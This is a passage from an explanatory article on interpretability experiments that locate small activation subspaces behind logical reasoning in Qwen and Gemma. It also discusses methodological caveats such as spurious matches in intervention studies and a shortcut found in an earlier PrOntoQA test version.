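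At a chosen layer, the researchers searched for the smallest subspace, or set of directions, that would preserve the model's answers after they replaced everything else with average values. Two directions were enough in Qwen, whose activations have 4,096 numbers per token, and one was enough in Gemma. The researchers then tried removing only these directions.

| Task | Subspace removed | Only the subspace kept |
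|---|---|---|
| Logic, including items with nonwords | Fell from 97–99% to 50–51% | 96–99% |
| Facts, word recall, cognitive control and multiplication | Largely unchanged | Fell to chance or below |
| Predicting ordinary text | Largely unchanged | Much worse |
| PrOntoQA, with invented categories | Affected | Affected |

The search for the subspace used only ordinary words, so the result for nonwords is good evidence that the subspace doesn't depend on particular vocabulary. But one or two directions can hardly contain a whole inference. They may only carry the final label, "valid" or "invalid", from the layers that compute it to the layers that produce the answer. Removing that label would also reduce accuracy to 50%.

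Most of their tasks used "1" and "2" as answer labels, so Kean and Boix-Adsera checked whether the subspace merely selected the label. It did in Qwen's last tested layer, where removing it reduced accuracy on factual questions with those labels to zero but had no effect on the same questions with "A" and "B". In the middle layers used for the main result, removing the subspace largely didn't affect factual questions with "1" and "2", so it wasn't just selecting the label there.

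PrOntoQA was the only task that required several steps of deduction about invented categories. Before any intervention, Qwen scored 73.6% and Gemma 98.9%. Both interventions probably lowered these scores, which would mean that such deductions depend on the subspace and on something outside it.

In an earlier version of the task, every false statement named a category that didn't appear in the text, so answering "true" whenever the category appeared got all 800 items right without any deduction. Qwen scored 99.8% on that version, about 26 points more than on the corrected one. Careful inspection of the test items was enough to find this shortcut, without access to the model's internals.

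### From stated rules to unstated principles

An intervention is convincing only if the link between the activations and the hypothesis is simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if this link can be as complicated as needed. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. Adding one list of numbers, as Feng and Steinhardt did, is much less likely to produce such a spurious match. Rodriguez and colleagues' trained search is more likely to produce one, but they checked that it worked less well when they replaced "yes" and "no" with irrelevant words.

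The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Most used open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations, and nearly all the texts followed short templates. In the syllogism and conditional tasks, the rule was in the text, while in the pattern tasks it was shown through examples. Property inheritance comes closest to testing an unstated principle, because the model has to supply both the fact that robins are birds and the rule that members of a category share its properties.

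None of these studies tested a physical principle such as the one about weight and floating. Researchers could test it by finding the activations that represent which of two familiar objects is lighter, then exchanging them between a prindag and a fluberg. If the exchange reversed the answers to both "which floats more?" and "which is easier to lift?", that would be good evidence that the model applies what it knows about weight. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses a similar design for grammar, finding interventions on known nouns and then testing them on newly added ones such as "wug".
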